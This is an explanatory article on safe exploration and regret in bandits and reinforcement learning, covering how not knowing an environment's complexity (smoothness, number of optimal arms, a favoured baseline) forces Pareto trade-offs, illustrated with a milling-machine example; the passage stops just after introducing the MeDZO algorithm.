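# The cost of not knowing environment complexity for safe exploration by learning agents

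## Learning by trial, regret and problem complexity

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial how to act in an unfamiliar environment without doing serious damage along the way. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, takes actions, receives numerical rewards and uses the results to choose better actions later. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe safe exploration in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* as a fundamental challenge that limits the use of such agents in the real world.

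Every agent that learns only from the results of its own actions starts with some assumption about how complex its environment is: how abruptly rewards change between similar actions, how many features matter, how often conditions shift, and how long a mistake takes to undo. The designer seldom knows these things in advance. This often matters a great deal for such agents, and even more when a wrong assumption can lead to an action that breaks something. It matters little in much of machine learning, because a program can infer the complexity from its data with little loss in performance.

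### Bandits, contexts and states

A workshop has a new milling machine with K speed settings. Each finished part gets a quality score between 0 and 1, and scores vary even among parts cut at the same speed. The operator, who might be a person or a program, has T parts to cut and wants the highest total score. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) sets out the basic version, in which each action has a fixed distribution of rewards that the agent doesn't know. After each round, the agent sees only the reward of the action it took, which is called bandit feedback. The number of rounds, T, is called the horizon.

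Engineers tune machines by trial. *Performance-driven Constrained Optimal Auto-Tuner for MPC* (2025) is about tuning controllers for racing. A setting is a choice of parameters in the controller's cost function, and its score is the lap time.

Now suppose the blanks differ in hardness, and the operator can measure each blank's hardness before choosing a speed. The best speed then depends on the hardness, so the operator has to learn a policy, a rule that assigns a speed to each hardness. This problem is a contextual bandit, with hardness as the context.

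In both versions, the setting chosen for one part has no effect on later parts. This changes if the cutting tool wears, because a fast setting may produce a good part now but leave a blunter tool for the next one. A Markov decision process describes this case. It consists of a set of states (here, degrees of wear), the actions available in each state, the rewards, and the probabilities of the next state, which depend only on the current state and action. A multi-armed bandit is a Markov decision process with one state, as *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out. So a lower limit on the losses of bandit algorithms also holds for any class of Markov decision processes that includes the bandits.

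### Regret and the rate √(KT)

Regret is the reward lost over a run compared with always acting optimally. Write μ(a) for the average score of setting a, M for the highest of these averages, and aₜ for the setting used on part t. Then

Regret = M·T − Σ μ(aₜ),

where the sum runs over t = 1, …, T. In a contextual bandit the comparison is with the best policy. Regret that grows in proportion to T means that the agent goes on losing the same amount per round however long it runs. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, and this is the least one asks of a learning algorithm.

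The obvious strategy, trying each setting once and then always using the one with the better average so far, fails even this test. In an example from Foster and Rakhlin's *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), setting 1 always scores 1/2, while setting 2 scores 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0. With probability 1/4, the first trial of setting 2 scores 0. The operator then uses setting 1 for every later part and loses an average of 1/4 point on each. These runs alone contribute about T/16 to the expected regret, and runs in which setting 2 falls behind later, for instance after scores of 1, 0 and 0, add more. Foster and Rakhlin attribute the failure to bandit feedback. If the operator could see what both settings would have scored on each part, later scores would soon correct the unlucky average for setting 2.

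The usual solution is to track how uncertain each average is. After n trials of a setting, the observed average is within √(2 log T / n) of the true one with very high probability. The interval extending that far on either side of the observed average is a simple confidence set, meaning the range of values or models that the agent still treats as possible given its data. After a single bad trial, a setting's interval is still wide, so the agent does not yet have grounds to drop it. One algorithm drops a setting only when the top of its interval falls below the bottom of another's. Another, upper confidence bound (UCB), always tries the setting whose interval has the highest top, a principle called optimism under uncertainty.

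Slivkins proves that the elimination algorithm has regret of at most order √(KT log T). Testing every setting equally often in an opening phase, then committing to the apparent winner, gives a bound that grows as T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring K and the logarithms, the bound is 1,000 for elimination and 10,000 for the two-phase method.

No algorithm can keep its regret below √(KT)/20 on every problem, as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) prove in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*. They consider K settings that all score 1 with probability 1/2, except for one whose probability is higher by √(K/T). Over T rounds, at least one setting gets no more than T/K trials, which is only enough to estimate its average to within about √(K/T). If that setting is the better one, the algorithm can fail to identify it. Missing it adds √(K/T) to the regret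 each round, which comes to √(KT) over T rounds.

"Of order √(KT)" means equal to √(KT) up to a constant factor that does not depend on K or T. O marks an upper bound of this kind, Ω a lower bound, and Θ both; a tilde over the letter means that the formula also leaves out logarithmic factors. *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) gives the worst-case regret for K actions as Θ(√(KT)) when T is at least K. With 10 settings and 1,000 parts, √(KT) is 100, or a tenth of a point per part. With 100,000 parts it is 1,000, or a hundredth of a point per part. The constant factors would change these figures, but the regret per part would still fall as the number of parts grows.

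The minimax rate is the smallest worst-case regret that any algorithm can guarantee over a given class of problems. The class is fixed before the algorithm is chosen, so it represents whatever the designer knows beforehand, and a different class can call for a different algorithm.

### Complexity parameters and nested classes

A rate of √(KT) is useless if the machine has a continuous speed dial, because K is then infinite. The agent can learn only if trials at one speed give some information about other speeds. For example, nearby speeds might produce similar parts, or the score might be a weighted sum of a few measurable features. Each such assumption defines a class of problems, and a single number, the complexity parameter, usually determines how hard the class is. For contextual bandits whose reward function belongs to a known class, *Model selection for contextual bandits* (Foster,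 Krishnamurthy and Luo, 2019) gives the optimal regret as order √(T·C), ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the number of actions. C is the number of features d if the class consists of linear functions, and the logarithm of the number of functions if the class is finite.

The parameters that matter for bandits, reinforcement learning and safe exploration are these:

| Complexity parameter | What it measures | Underestimating complexity means assuming |
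|---|---|---|
| Smoothness exponent | How fast the difference in reward shrinks as two actions get closer; higher is smoother | too high an exponent |
| Lipschitz constant | The steepest rate at which reward can change with the action or context | too low a constant |
| Dimension | The number of features that affect the reward | too few features |
| Size of the policy set | How many rules the agent must choose among | too small a set |
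| Number of switches | How often the best action changes during the run | too few changes |
| RKHS norm | How strongly a function varies relative to a chosen kernel (a measure of similarity between actions) | too low a bound |
| Diameter | The worst expected travel time between states | too short a time |
| Bias span | The largest difference in long-run advantage between states | too small a difference |

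The literature has no convention for what counts as underestimating or overestimating complexity, so the last column uses one throughout. Underestimating complexity means assuming that the environment is simpler than it is, and overestimating it means assuming that the environment is more complex. A smoother function is simpler, so overestimating smoothness means underestimating complexity.

Each class defined in this way contains the smaller ones. A score that depends linearly on 4 features is also a linear function of 400, with 396 of the weights at zero. Similarly, the polynomials of degree at most 3 include those of degree at most 2, an example from Zhu and Nowak's *Pareto Optimal Model Selection in Linear Bandits* (2022). Change over time fits the same scheme. *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits* (2021) treats each possible schedule of actions with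 S switches as a policy, and the logarithm of the number of such policies is roughly proportional to S.

Because the classes are nested, overestimating the number of relevant features has different consequences from underestimating it. An algorithm designed for 400 features keeps its guarantee for 400 even when only 4 matter. Over 10,000 rounds, √(dT) is 200 for d = 4 and 2,000 for d = 400, so the overestimate makes this term ten times larger. An algorithm designed for 4 features has no guarantee if a fifth matters, because the best policy may lie outside the set it considers, in which case its regret can grow in proportion to T.

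Ideally, an algorithm would adapt, meaning it would match the regret possible when the complexity parameter is known without being told that parameter. If no algorithm can do this, the extra regret that every algorithm must incur is the cost of adaptation.

### Why adaptation looked achievable

In supervised learning, not knowing the problem's complexity does very little harm. Suppose the workshop hands over a log of past parts, with the features and score of each, and asks for a model that predicts scores. Nobody knows how many features the model needs. Structural risk minimization, a method dating back to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in the 1970s, handles this problem.

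1. Arrange the candidate models in classes 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give class n a weight w(n), with the weights adding up to at most 1. A common choice is w(n) = 6/(π²n²).
2. Fix a total probability of error δ. For each class, compute a margin within which the true error of every model in the class lies close to its error on the log, except with probability w(n)·δ. Because the weights add up to at most 1, all the margins hold together except with probability δ.
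3. Choose the model for which the error on the log plus the margin of its class is smallest.

The method needs few extra examples because the margins depend on the permitted probability of failure, δ, only through its logarithm. Dividing δ by something like n² adds a term like 2 log n. *Measure Theoretic Approach to Nonuniform Learnability* (2020) restates the textbook bound: if the right class is the nth and the target accuracy is ε, a learner that doesn't know this needs at most on the order of log(2n)/ε² extra examples. That extra grows only logarithmically with n, so going from the 10th class to the 1,000th multiplies it by about two and a half. *A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes* (2025) objects that one must fix the weights before seeing the data, so the method has to work with the worst-case complexity of each class even when the actual data are more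 favorable.

This still holds when the learner must act round by round. An investor who buys one stock a day can look up how all the others performed, and so has full information. For this setting, Foster, Krishnamurthy and Luo (2020), in *Open Problem*, cite a regret guarantee of order √(T(log Nₘ + log m)) against the best policy in class m, for every m at once, where Nₘ is the number of policies in the class. Not knowing m adds only the log m term. They asked whether the same guarantee is possible for contextual bandits.

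Bandit feedback makes the question hard. In supervised learning, one log can be used to judge all the classes, including the ones the method rejects, but the operator at the machine has no such log. To find out whether 4 features are enough, the operator has to cut parts at settings that look pointless if they are, and each such part reduces the reward. Without those trials, the data may keep fitting the simple model even if it is wrong, and the operator would have no way to detect the mistake. Foster and colleagues (2019) note that different classes need different amounts of exploration, and that both too much and too little can cause significant regret.

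Zhu and Nowak proved that no algorithm for linear bandits achieves regret of order √(dT) for all values of d at once. At best, an algorithm can reach a point on a Pareto frontier, the set of guarantees that cannot be improved on one class of problems without worsening on another. Ji and colleagues survey results showing that algorithms can adapt to an unknown noise variance, but not in general to an unknown smoothness of the reward function, range of rewards, or position in a nested sequence of classes.

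### Actions that must not be tried at all

So far, a single trial could at worst waste one part. Suppose instead that some speeds shatter the tool and wreck the spindle. UCB begins by trying every setting once, so its first pass could end the run.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, observe that nearly all of the standard theory assumes that every error is recoverable. In bandits, the assumption is that rewards are bounded. In Markov decision processes, it is usually either that the environment resets after each episode or that the agent can get from any state to any other. Without such an assumption, the usual guarantees fail. Liaw and Plaut study an agent that may act or abstain in each round. Acting can do unlimited harm, and the harm can grow with the situation's distance from familiar ones. If that distance has an infinite average, any algorithm that always acts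 in the first round has infinite expected regret on some problem.

More caution alone is not a solution, because the agent still has to find out which actions are harmful without taking them. The "Heaven or Hell problem", which Liaw and Plaut take from Plaut's earlier work, has two actions, one with unlimited positive reward and one with unlimited negative reward. Nothing distinguishes them before the first trial, so an agent can only guess. Safe learning needs some assumption that lets the agent use what it learned from the actions it has tried to judge those it hasn't. The table above lists most of these assumptions.

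Researchers state the safety requirement in two main ways. Some make harm part of the reward, as a very large loss or a trap the agent cannot escape. Others add a constraint separate from the reward. *SafeAdapt* (2026) uses a strict constraint, under which an action is safe only if it has no chance of leading to an unsafe next state. An agent that is still learning cannot yet identify all such actions, so it relies on a safe set, which contains the actions that meet the constraint with high probability, given its current data and assumptions.

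The confidence set is also used for safety. An optimistic agent acts on the favourable end of the interval, expecting later gains to make up for a disappointing trial, but a safe agent has to hold back until even the unfavourable end is acceptable. The same idea applies when the uncertainty concerns a whole model of the environment. The algorithm of Vignola and colleagues, for example, draws a finite number of models of how the system might behave and enforces the safety constraints on all of them jointly.

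How far the safe set extends depends on the complexity the designer assumes. Suppose vibration at 1,000 revolutions per minute is 6 units below the level that damages the spindle, and the designer assumes vibration rises by at most 2 units per 100 revolutions. Every speed from 1,000 to 1,300 then enters the safe set without a trial. SafeOpt, a well-known algorithm for safe tuning, extends its safe set by this kind of reasoning. If the true rate is 6 units per 100 revolutions, the designer has underestimated complexity, and the agent may damage the spindle at speeds above 1,100 that it calculates to be safe. If the designer overestimates complexity and assumes 60 units per 100 revolutions, the safe set ends at 1,010. On a dial that moves in steps of 50, the agent then never tries a higher speed, and if the best speed is 1,050, it loses the same amount on every part it cuts.

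## Why low regret on easy problems forces high regret on hard ones

Suppose the workshop has run its milling machine at one speed for years and now wants an algorithm to try 99 others. The old speed may well be the best one, and if it is, the manager wants the search to incur very little regret. *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) works out how much regret the algorithm must risk when another speed is better in order to guarantee this. This is about the simplest adaptation problem there is. The problems in which the old speed is best form a small class within the class of all problems, and the algorithm does not know whether its problem belongs to that small class.

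When an agent doesn't know how complex its environment is, keeping regret low on easy problems forces it to incur much higher regret on hard ones. The lower bounds for unknown smoothness and for nested policy classes follow from much the same argument.

### Two worlds that look alike

In a case with only two speeds and a million parts, the old speed scores 0.5 on average and the new one averages either 0.49 or 0.51. The scores of individual parts vary far more than that, so telling 0.49 from 0.51 takes on the order of 1/0.01², or 10,000, trials of the new speed. If the new speed is worse, each trial loses 0.01 points on average, and the 10,000 trials together lose about 100 points.

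If a manager allows only 10 points of regret when the old speed is best, the algorithm can try the new speed only about 1,000 times. That is too few trials to tell reliably whether the new speed averages 0.49 or 0.51, so the algorithm has to stay with the old speed in both cases. If the new speed is better, this loses 0.01 points on nearly every part, or about 10,000 points in total.

Larger differences can be detected with less regret. Detecting a difference of ε takes about 1/ε² trials, each losing ε, for a total regret of about 1/ε. An algorithm with a regret budget of B₁ therefore can't detect an advantage smaller than about 1/B₁, and missing an advantage of that size for T rounds adds T/B₁ regret. With a budget of 10, the algorithm can miss an advantage of 0.1 and lose 100,000 points over a million rounds. Better timing of the trials doesn't help, since only trials of the new speed provide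 information about it.

Lattimore's proof extends this to K settings. Rᵢ is the worst-case regret against setting i, the most by which the algorithm's expected total can fall short of the expected total from using setting i throughout. The averages of any two settings differ by at most 1, and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1. Lattimore numbers the settings so that R₁ is the smallest regret, and sets aside any setting whose regret exceeds T/8.

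1. In the base world, setting 1 averages 1/2 and every other setting k averages 1/2 − εₖ, where εₖ = 4Rₖ/T.
2. World k is identical except that setting k averages 1/2 + εₖ, which makes it the best.
3. In world k, each round spent on another setting loses at least εₖ. The total loss is at most Rₖ, so the algorithm spends at most Rₖ/εₖ = T/4 rounds elsewhere and at least 3T/4 on setting k. For the same reason it spends at least 3T/4 rounds on setting 1 in the base world, which leaves at most T/4 for setting k.
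4. The expected number of trials of setting k must therefore differ by at least T/2 between the base world and world k. Only those trials can reveal which world it is, because every other setting behaves identically in both. Let Nₖ be their expected number in the base world. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result on how far two probability distributions can differ, limits the change in the expected count to T·εₖ·√Nₖ. Hence Nₖ is at least 1/(4εₖ²).
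5. In the base world each of these trials loses εₖ. Setting k alone then adds at least 1/(4εₖ) to the regret, which equals T/(16Rₖ). Summing over k shows that R₁ is at least a constant times Σ T/Rₖ.

The same inequality holds for every other setting i. Multiplying the sum by Rᵢ/R₁, which is at least 1, turns the term T/Rᵢ into T/R₁ and can only enlarge the remaining terms. So, up to constant factors, an algorithm can guarantee regrets B₁, …, B_K only if

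Bᵢ ≥ Σ T/Bⱼ for every i,

where the sum runs over all settings j other than i. The one exception is a Bᵢ that is already as large as T, which promises nothing.

The proof depends on noise in the scores. If every part cut at a given speed received the same score, one trial of each speed would show which is best.

### What favouring one setting costs

With T = 1,000,000 and K = 100, and ignoring constants, an algorithm that treats all speeds alike can guarantee regret of at most √(99 × 1,000,000), or about 10,000, against each. If the manager wants at most 1,000 against the old speed, the inequality forces a regret of at least 99 × 1,000,000/1,000 = 99,000 against some other speed. Lowering the target to 100 raises that minimum to 990,000, nearly everything the workshop could lose in a million rounds. For regret against the old speed to stay constant as T grows, regret against every other speed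 must grow in proportion to T.

The inequality leaves little room to protect most speeds by giving up on a few. Suppose the manager still wants a regret of 1,000 for the old speed and gives up completely on 50 of the other 99. The remaining 49 can then have a regret of about 52,000 each instead of 99,000. Abandoning half the speeds only about halves the regret for the rest, which is still five times what they would have if all speeds were treated equally. As Lattimore puts it, the learner must in effect pick one arm to favour, and after that has very little choice.

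An algorithm that Lattimore calls unbalanced MOSS achieves every combination the inequality permits, up to a constant. MOSS is an optimistic algorithm like UCB, but its regret is of order √(KT) with no logarithm. The unbalanced version computes nᵢ = (T/Bᵢ)² for each setting, and after N trials of a setting gives it the index

observed average + √((4/N)·log⁺(nᵢ/N)) − 1/√nᵢ,

where log⁺ is the logarithm, replaced by zero whenever it would be negative. The algorithm always uses the setting with the highest index. The middle term is the usual bonus for uncertainty, and it vanishes once the setting has had nᵢ trials. The last term is a permanent handicap equal to Bᵢ/T.

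In the example with 1,000 for the old speed and 99,000 for the others, each rival loses its bonus after about 100 trials and has a handicap of 0.099. The old speed keeps its bonus for the whole run and has a handicap of 0.001. If the old speed is best, the algorithm loses around 0.1 points each time it tries a rival, which adds up to about 10 points per rival over 100 trials and about 1,000 points for all 99. If a rival is better by 0.09, its handicap outweighs its advantage, so the algorithm eventually settles on the old speed and loses up to 90,000 points over the run.

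The proved constant is 252, so the guarantee gives little information at these sizes. The theorem mainly describes how the regrets scale against one another. Lattimore's simulations show the same pattern at a smaller scale. With two settings, 5,000 rounds and targets of about 17 and 292, unbalanced MOSS did much better than ordinary MOSS when the favoured setting was best and much worse when it wasn't. With ten settings and graded targets, it did better when the best setting was one of the two most favoured and worse when it was one of the other eight.

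The trade-off also appears when the simple class is defined by something other than a favourite. In *Causal Bandits*, Liu, Attias and Roy (2024) studied an agent that sees an extra variable after each action. Suppose the operator sorts each finished part into one of 4 surface grades and knows how often each speed produces each grade. If speed affects the score only through the grade, the agent has to learn about 4 grades instead of 100 speeds, and can achieve regret of about √(4T), or 2,000. Liu and colleagues proved that if the agent doesn't know whether this condition holds, its regret when the condition holds, multiplied by its regret over all problems, is at least of order KT. An algorithm that achieves 2,000 in the simple case must risk about 50,000 in general, five times the 10,000 it could have guaranteed by ignoring the grades.

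### Why full feedback makes favouritism cheap

This tradeoff does not apply to an agent with full feedback, such as the investor in stocks, because the agent also sees the results of options it does not choose.

The usual method is to give each option a prior weight, as structural risk minimization does with classes of models, and to demand more evidence before switching to an option of low weight. Hutter and Poland (2005), in *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader*, proved a guarantee of this kind for arbitrary weights, even with infinitely many options. In the form given by Koolen, in *The Pareto Regret Frontier*, the regret against an option with weight q is of order √(T·ln(1/q)). Cutting a weight by a factor of a thousand only adds about 7 to the logarithm. For a million rounds and 100 options, and again ignoring constants, the two kinds of feedback compare as follows:

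| Regret allowed against the favoured option | Regret against the others, bandit feedback | Regret against the others, full feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No favourite | 10,000 | 2,100 |
| 1,000 | 99,000 | 2,200 |
| 100 | 990,000 | 3,000 |

For two options, Koolen found the exact trade-off between the two regrets in long runs, including constants. Over a million rounds, treating the options equally gives a regret of about 400 against each. An agent that accepts a regret of 3,000 against one can reduce its regret against the other to about 0.4. Under bandit feedback, a regret that small against one option would mean a regret proportional to the number of rounds, T, against the other.

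*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) has since gone further under full feedback, with an algorithm whose regret against a trusted baseline is of order log² T. Its regret against everything else is within logarithmic factors of the best possible rate, whether losses are random or chosen by an opponent, and the algorithm does not need to know in advance which. Full feedback does not fit the milling machine, though Hu and colleagues argue that it is the natural model in some areas where safety matters, such as finance.

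One exception under bandit feedback is consistent with the two-world argument. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) consider a random baseline that plays every action with probability at least δ. An agent following this baseline has no regret against it and still gathers data on every action. Their algorithm starts by following the baseline almost all the time and gives a small share α of its choices to an ordinary learning algorithm. Each time the data show that the baseline is doing badly, it doubles α and restarts the learner. By then it has outperformed the baseline by enough to offset nearly all it could lose in the next phase, so its expected regret against the baseline never exceeds 1. Its regret against the best action is of order √T/δ, up to logarithms.

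With 100 actions, δ is at most 1/100, so √T/δ is at least 100,000 over a million rounds. Müller and colleagues also show that some dependence on 1/δ is unavoidable. The result suits games like rock-paper-scissors, where the safe strategy is to randomize evenly. It doesn't help a workshop whose baseline is a single trusted speed, because the workshop learns nothing about other speeds by running at that one.

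### When the number of best settings is unknown

Many problems have more than one right answer. If 25 of the 100 speeds are tied for best, the workshop doesn't need to test all 100. It can draw enough speeds at random to include one of the best with high probability, and run a standard algorithm on those. With A optimal settings out of K, this gives regret of about √(KT/A), so the problem gets easier as A grows. But the number of settings to draw depends on A.

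Zhu and Nowak (2020), in *On Regret with Multiple Best Arms*, proved that no algorithm can achieve the best rate for every A at once. Their bound has the same form as Lattimore's, so the lower the regret is when many settings are optimal, the higher it must be when few are. Ji and colleagues have now extended the result to nearly the whole range of A. They first sharpen the rate for known A to (K − A)√T/√(KA), up to logarithmic factors. The new rate is much lower when almost every setting is optimal. If 99 of 100 are, the old formula gives a regret of about 1,000 over a million rounds and the new one about 10.

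They then show that an algorithm with near-optimal regret on problems with A optimal settings must have about √(A/B) times the best possible regret on some problem with only B. Suppose the workshop tunes its algorithm for 25 good speeds, but there is only one. The best possible regret is then about 10,000, but the tuned algorithm's regret can reach 50,000. Designers who overestimate the number of good settings underestimate the problem's complexity. To avoid the extra regret, they need to know that number to within logarithmic factors.

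Earlier proofs did not cover cases where A + B exceeds K because the two-world argument requires two worlds with no optimal setting in common, so that every choice is wrong in at least one of them. If one world has 97 optimal settings out of 100 and the other has 5, they must share at least two. An algorithm that always used a shared setting would have no regret in either world and would never need to tell them apart.

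Ji and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing many worlds with a single reference world in which all K settings have the same average. No choice causes regret in the reference world, but how the algorithm divides its trials among the settings there still shows what it can detect in the other worlds.

- Lower any group of K − A settings slightly, and the result is a problem with exactly A optimal settings. An algorithm that often gave this group many trials in the reference world would do the same here, before it could notice the difference, and would lose reward each time. Near-optimal regret for A therefore limits how often any such group can receive many trials. This applies to every group, so the algorithm cannot rely on one fixed setting either.
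- The limit carries over to larger groups. In the reference world, a group of B settings has a substantial chance of receiving no more than about T·B²/K² trials. For B = 5, K = 100 and a million rounds, that is 2,500 trials, whereas an even spread would give the group 50,000.
- Now raise those B settings by about K/(B√T), here 0.02. With so few trials the algorithm is likely to miss the improvement, and it loses 0.02 on most rounds, or about 20,000 points. An algorithm designed for 5 optimal settings could have kept its regret to about 4,500.

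The proof also needs a finer comparison between worlds than Pinsker's inequality provides. When K − A is small, the probabilities in the first step are small too, and an additive error could be larger than they are. Ji and colleagues instead use a multiplicative bound, which shows that when the group's averages drop, an event keeps at least half its reference-world probability, apart from a negligible term.

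The agent can avoid this penalty if it knows the average reward of the best setting. Zhu and Nowak give an algorithm that takes this average as an input and comes within logarithmic factors of the best rate for every A. Knowing the average helps because it differs between the two worlds in the argument. In Lattimore's construction it is 1/2 in the base world and 1/2 + εₖ in world k, so an agent that knew it could tell the two apart before its first trial.

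It also disappears if mistakes made during the search don't count. In *Bandits with many optimal arms*, de Heide, Cheshire and colleagues (2021) compared the goal of keeping regret low throughout the run with the goal of naming a best setting at the end. They proved that adapting to an unknown share of optimal settings is impossible for the first goal. For the second, they gave an algorithm that doesn't need to know the share and whose error probability is close to the lowest possible. A workshop would have the second goal if it could test its speeds on scrap metal and count only the parts it cut afterwards.

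## When the smoothness of the reward function is unknown

So far the milling machine has had a fixed list of speeds. If it has a continuous dial instead, the workshop has to rely on nearby speeds having similar scores. An algorithm that doesn't know how smoothly scores vary along the dial must lose more reward than one that does. In bandits, the extra factor grows as a power of T, whereas in most statistical problems unknown smoothness adds only a logarithmic factor to the error.

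### How fine a grid to use

Let x be the position of the dial, from 0 to 1, and f(x) the average score there. Hadiji (2019), in *Polynomial Cost of Adaptation for X-Armed Bandits*, assumes that some best position x* satisfies

f(x*) − f(x) ≤ L·|x* − x|^α for every x.

This is a Hölder condition with smoothness exponent α and constant L. With L = 1, setting a dial 0.01 away from its best position loses at most 0.1 points per part if α = 1/2, 0.01 if α = 1, and 0.0001 if α = 2. The peak can be needle-like if α = 1/2, tent-shaped if α = 1, and rounded if α = 2. Distances on the dial never exceed 1, so a function that satisfies the condition with α = 1 also satisfies it with α = 1/2. The classes are therefore nested, and a larger α gives a smaller class of smoother functions.

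The standard method, which goes back to Robert Kleinberg's CAB1 algorithm of 2004, divides the dial into K equal cells and treats each cell as one action. In the version considered here, the algorithm uses a cell by picking a random position inside it. Its regret has two parts:

- **Grid error.** The cell that contains x* is 1/K wide, so its average score is within L/K^α of the best. Over T rounds this loses at most T·L/K^α.
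- **Learning cost.** Finding the best of K cells costs about √(KT), just as it does with K separate speeds.

More cells reduce the grid error but raise the learning cost. The two are equal when K is about L^(2/(2α+1))·T^(1/(2α+1)), and the regret is then of order

L^(1/(2α+1))·T^((α+1)/(2α+1)).

No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For a million parts with L = 1, and ignoring constants here and in all the figures below, the workshop needs 100 cells when α = 1, and its regret is 10,000. When α = 1/2, it needs 1,000 cells, and its regret is 31,600. Adding dials increases the regret. With d dials the exponent of T becomes (α+d)/(2α+d), so four dials and α = 1 give a regret of 100,000.

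### What a wrong guess does

The designer needs α to choose the grid. Suppose the true exponent is 1 but the designer assumes 1/2, overestimating complexity. The grid then has 1,000 cells when 100 would do. The grid error falls to 1,000, but the loss from learning is 31,600, so the workshop gets only the guarantee for the rougher class.

Suppose the true exponent is 1/2 and the designer assumes 1. With 100 cells, the best cell can average 0.1 points below the best position, which loses 100,000 points over the run. The designer expected to lose 10,000, and would have lost 31,600 with the right grid. The mistake is not obvious from the scores, because the algorithm finds the best of its 100 cells.

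Hadiji points out that an algorithm that assumes too much smoothness has no guarantee a priori. For a plain grid, T·L/K^α still bounds the grid error, but a designer who doesn't know α and L cannot compute the bound.

Algorithms that permanently discard cells can do even worse. They use a few trials to estimate whether a cell could still contain the best action, and they may discard the right cell if scores vary more than the designer assumed. *Smoothness-Adaptive Contextual Bandits* (Gur, Momeni and Wager, 2021) analyses an elimination algorithm of this kind for problems with contexts. When the algorithm's assumed smoothness exponent is too high, its worst-case regret grows in proportion to T.

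Not knowing the constant L is less serious. If α = 1, a grid of T^(1/3) cells gives regret of order T^(2/3) for any fixed L, although the regret depends more heavily on L than it needs to. *Lipschitz Bandits without the Lipschitz Constant* (Bubeck, Stoltz and Yu, 2011) removes this extra dependence. Its algorithm first samples the whole range evenly, then estimates the steepest slope from the differences between neighbouring cells' averages and uses that estimate to choose a grid for the remaining rounds. This works only if the slope itself changes at a bounded rate. Otherwise, the estimate could miss a steep spike much narrower than a cell, because the spike would hardly affect the cell's average.

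### Why no algorithm can match both rates

*Adaptivity to Smoothness in X-armed bandits* (Locatelli and Carpentier, 2018) proved that no algorithm adapts optimally to unknown smoothness. The proof uses the two-world argument, but with many possible locations for a better action.

1. In the base world, scores are flat across the left half of the dial. The right half has a low, smooth peak that rises Δ/2 above the flat part.
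2. Each alternative world adds a spike of height Δ somewhere on the left. A spike with exponent α can be as narrow as Δ^(1/α), so there are about Δ^(−1/α) places to put it.
3. As with two speeds, checking one place takes about 1/Δ² trials and loses about 1/Δ points. Checking them all therefore costs about Δ^(−1/α) × Δ^(−1), or Δ^(−(α+1)/α).
4. If the algorithm's regret on smooth functions may not exceed B, it cannot afford a full search for spikes lower than about B^(−α/(α+1)). Missing a spike of that height for the whole run loses about T·B^(−α/(α+1)).

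Suppose the workshop wants a regret of 10,000 when α = 1, the same as if it knew the smoothness. For α = 1/2, step 4 gives a spike 0.046 points high and about 1/460 of the dial wide. Searching for it would take about 460 trials in each of 460 places, which would use up the entire regret allowance of 10,000. If the algorithm misses the spike, it loses about 46,400 points, compared with 31,600 for an algorithm designed for α = 1/2.

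The problem remains even when few speeds are near-optimal. *On Adaptivity in Active Sequential Learning* (Locatelli, 2021) gives an example in which the share of the dial scoring within δ of the best is at most proportional to δ. The best possible regret is then of order √T for α = 1 and T^(2/3) for α = 1/2. But any algorithm that achieves √T when α = 1 must have regret of at least order T^(3/4) on some problem with α = 1/2. For a million parts, T^(3/4) is about 31,600, while T^(2/3) is 10,000.

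The proof depends on the spike raising the best score on the dial, so an agent that knows the best score in advance can adapt to unknown smoothness, as Locatelli and Carpentier show. The same is true when the number of best settings is unknown. An agent can also adapt to unknown smoothness, up to logarithmic factors, if only its final choice of speed counts.

Locatelli relates the impossibility to an older result in statistics. A statistician can usually estimate a function about as accurately without knowing its smoothness as with it, but cannot in general build a confidence band that is both reliable and as narrow as the true smoothness would allow. This limit affects both optimistic and safe agents because they use such bands to choose their actions.

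### The best available compromises

Hadiji worked out exactly which combinations of regret are achievable when α and L are both unknown. Write θ(α) for the exponent of T in an algorithm's worst-case regret on functions with smoothness α, ignoring logarithmic factors. The Pareto frontier consists of the curves

θ(α) = max(m, 1 − m·α/(α+1)),

with one curve for each m from 1/2 to 1. The designer chooses m, which fixes the regret on very smooth functions at T^m. The other term is the lower bound from step 4 with B = T^m. Each curve meets the known-smoothness rate at only one value of α. For smoother functions the regret stays at T^m, so the algorithm gains nothing from the extra smoothness. For rougher functions it pays a cost of adaptation.

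For a million rounds and L = 1, the frontier compares with a grid of 100 cells, the right size for α = 1, as follows:

| True α | α known | Fixed grid of 100 cells | m = 1/2 | m = 2/3 | m = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 100,000 | 316,000 | 251,000 | 158,000 | 126,000 |
| 1/2 | 31,600 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 46,400 | 31,600 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 31,600 | 10,000 | 31,600 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 31,600 |
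| Very large | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 31,600 |

With m = 2/3, the algorithm's regret at α = 1 is 10,000, the same as if the smoothness were known. At α = 1/2, not knowing the smoothness raises its regret from 31,600 to 46,400. The fixed grid does equally well at α = 1 and above, but its regret is about twice as high on rougher functions. Judging by these rates alone, a designer who is unsure of α has good reason to replace the grid.

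Choosing m is harder. Setting it to 1/2 gives the lowest regret on very smooth functions but more than triples the regret at α = 1. Setting it to 3/4 protects against needle-like peaks but gives up most of the benefit of smoothness. No algorithm can avoid this choice by learning the right m during the run, because its guarantees would then lie below the frontier of achievable regret.

### How MeDZO reaches the frontier

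Hadiji's algorithm, MeDZO (short for "memorize, discretize, zoom out"), reaches every point on this frontier up to logarithmic factors. It takes B = T^m as input and does not need α or L.

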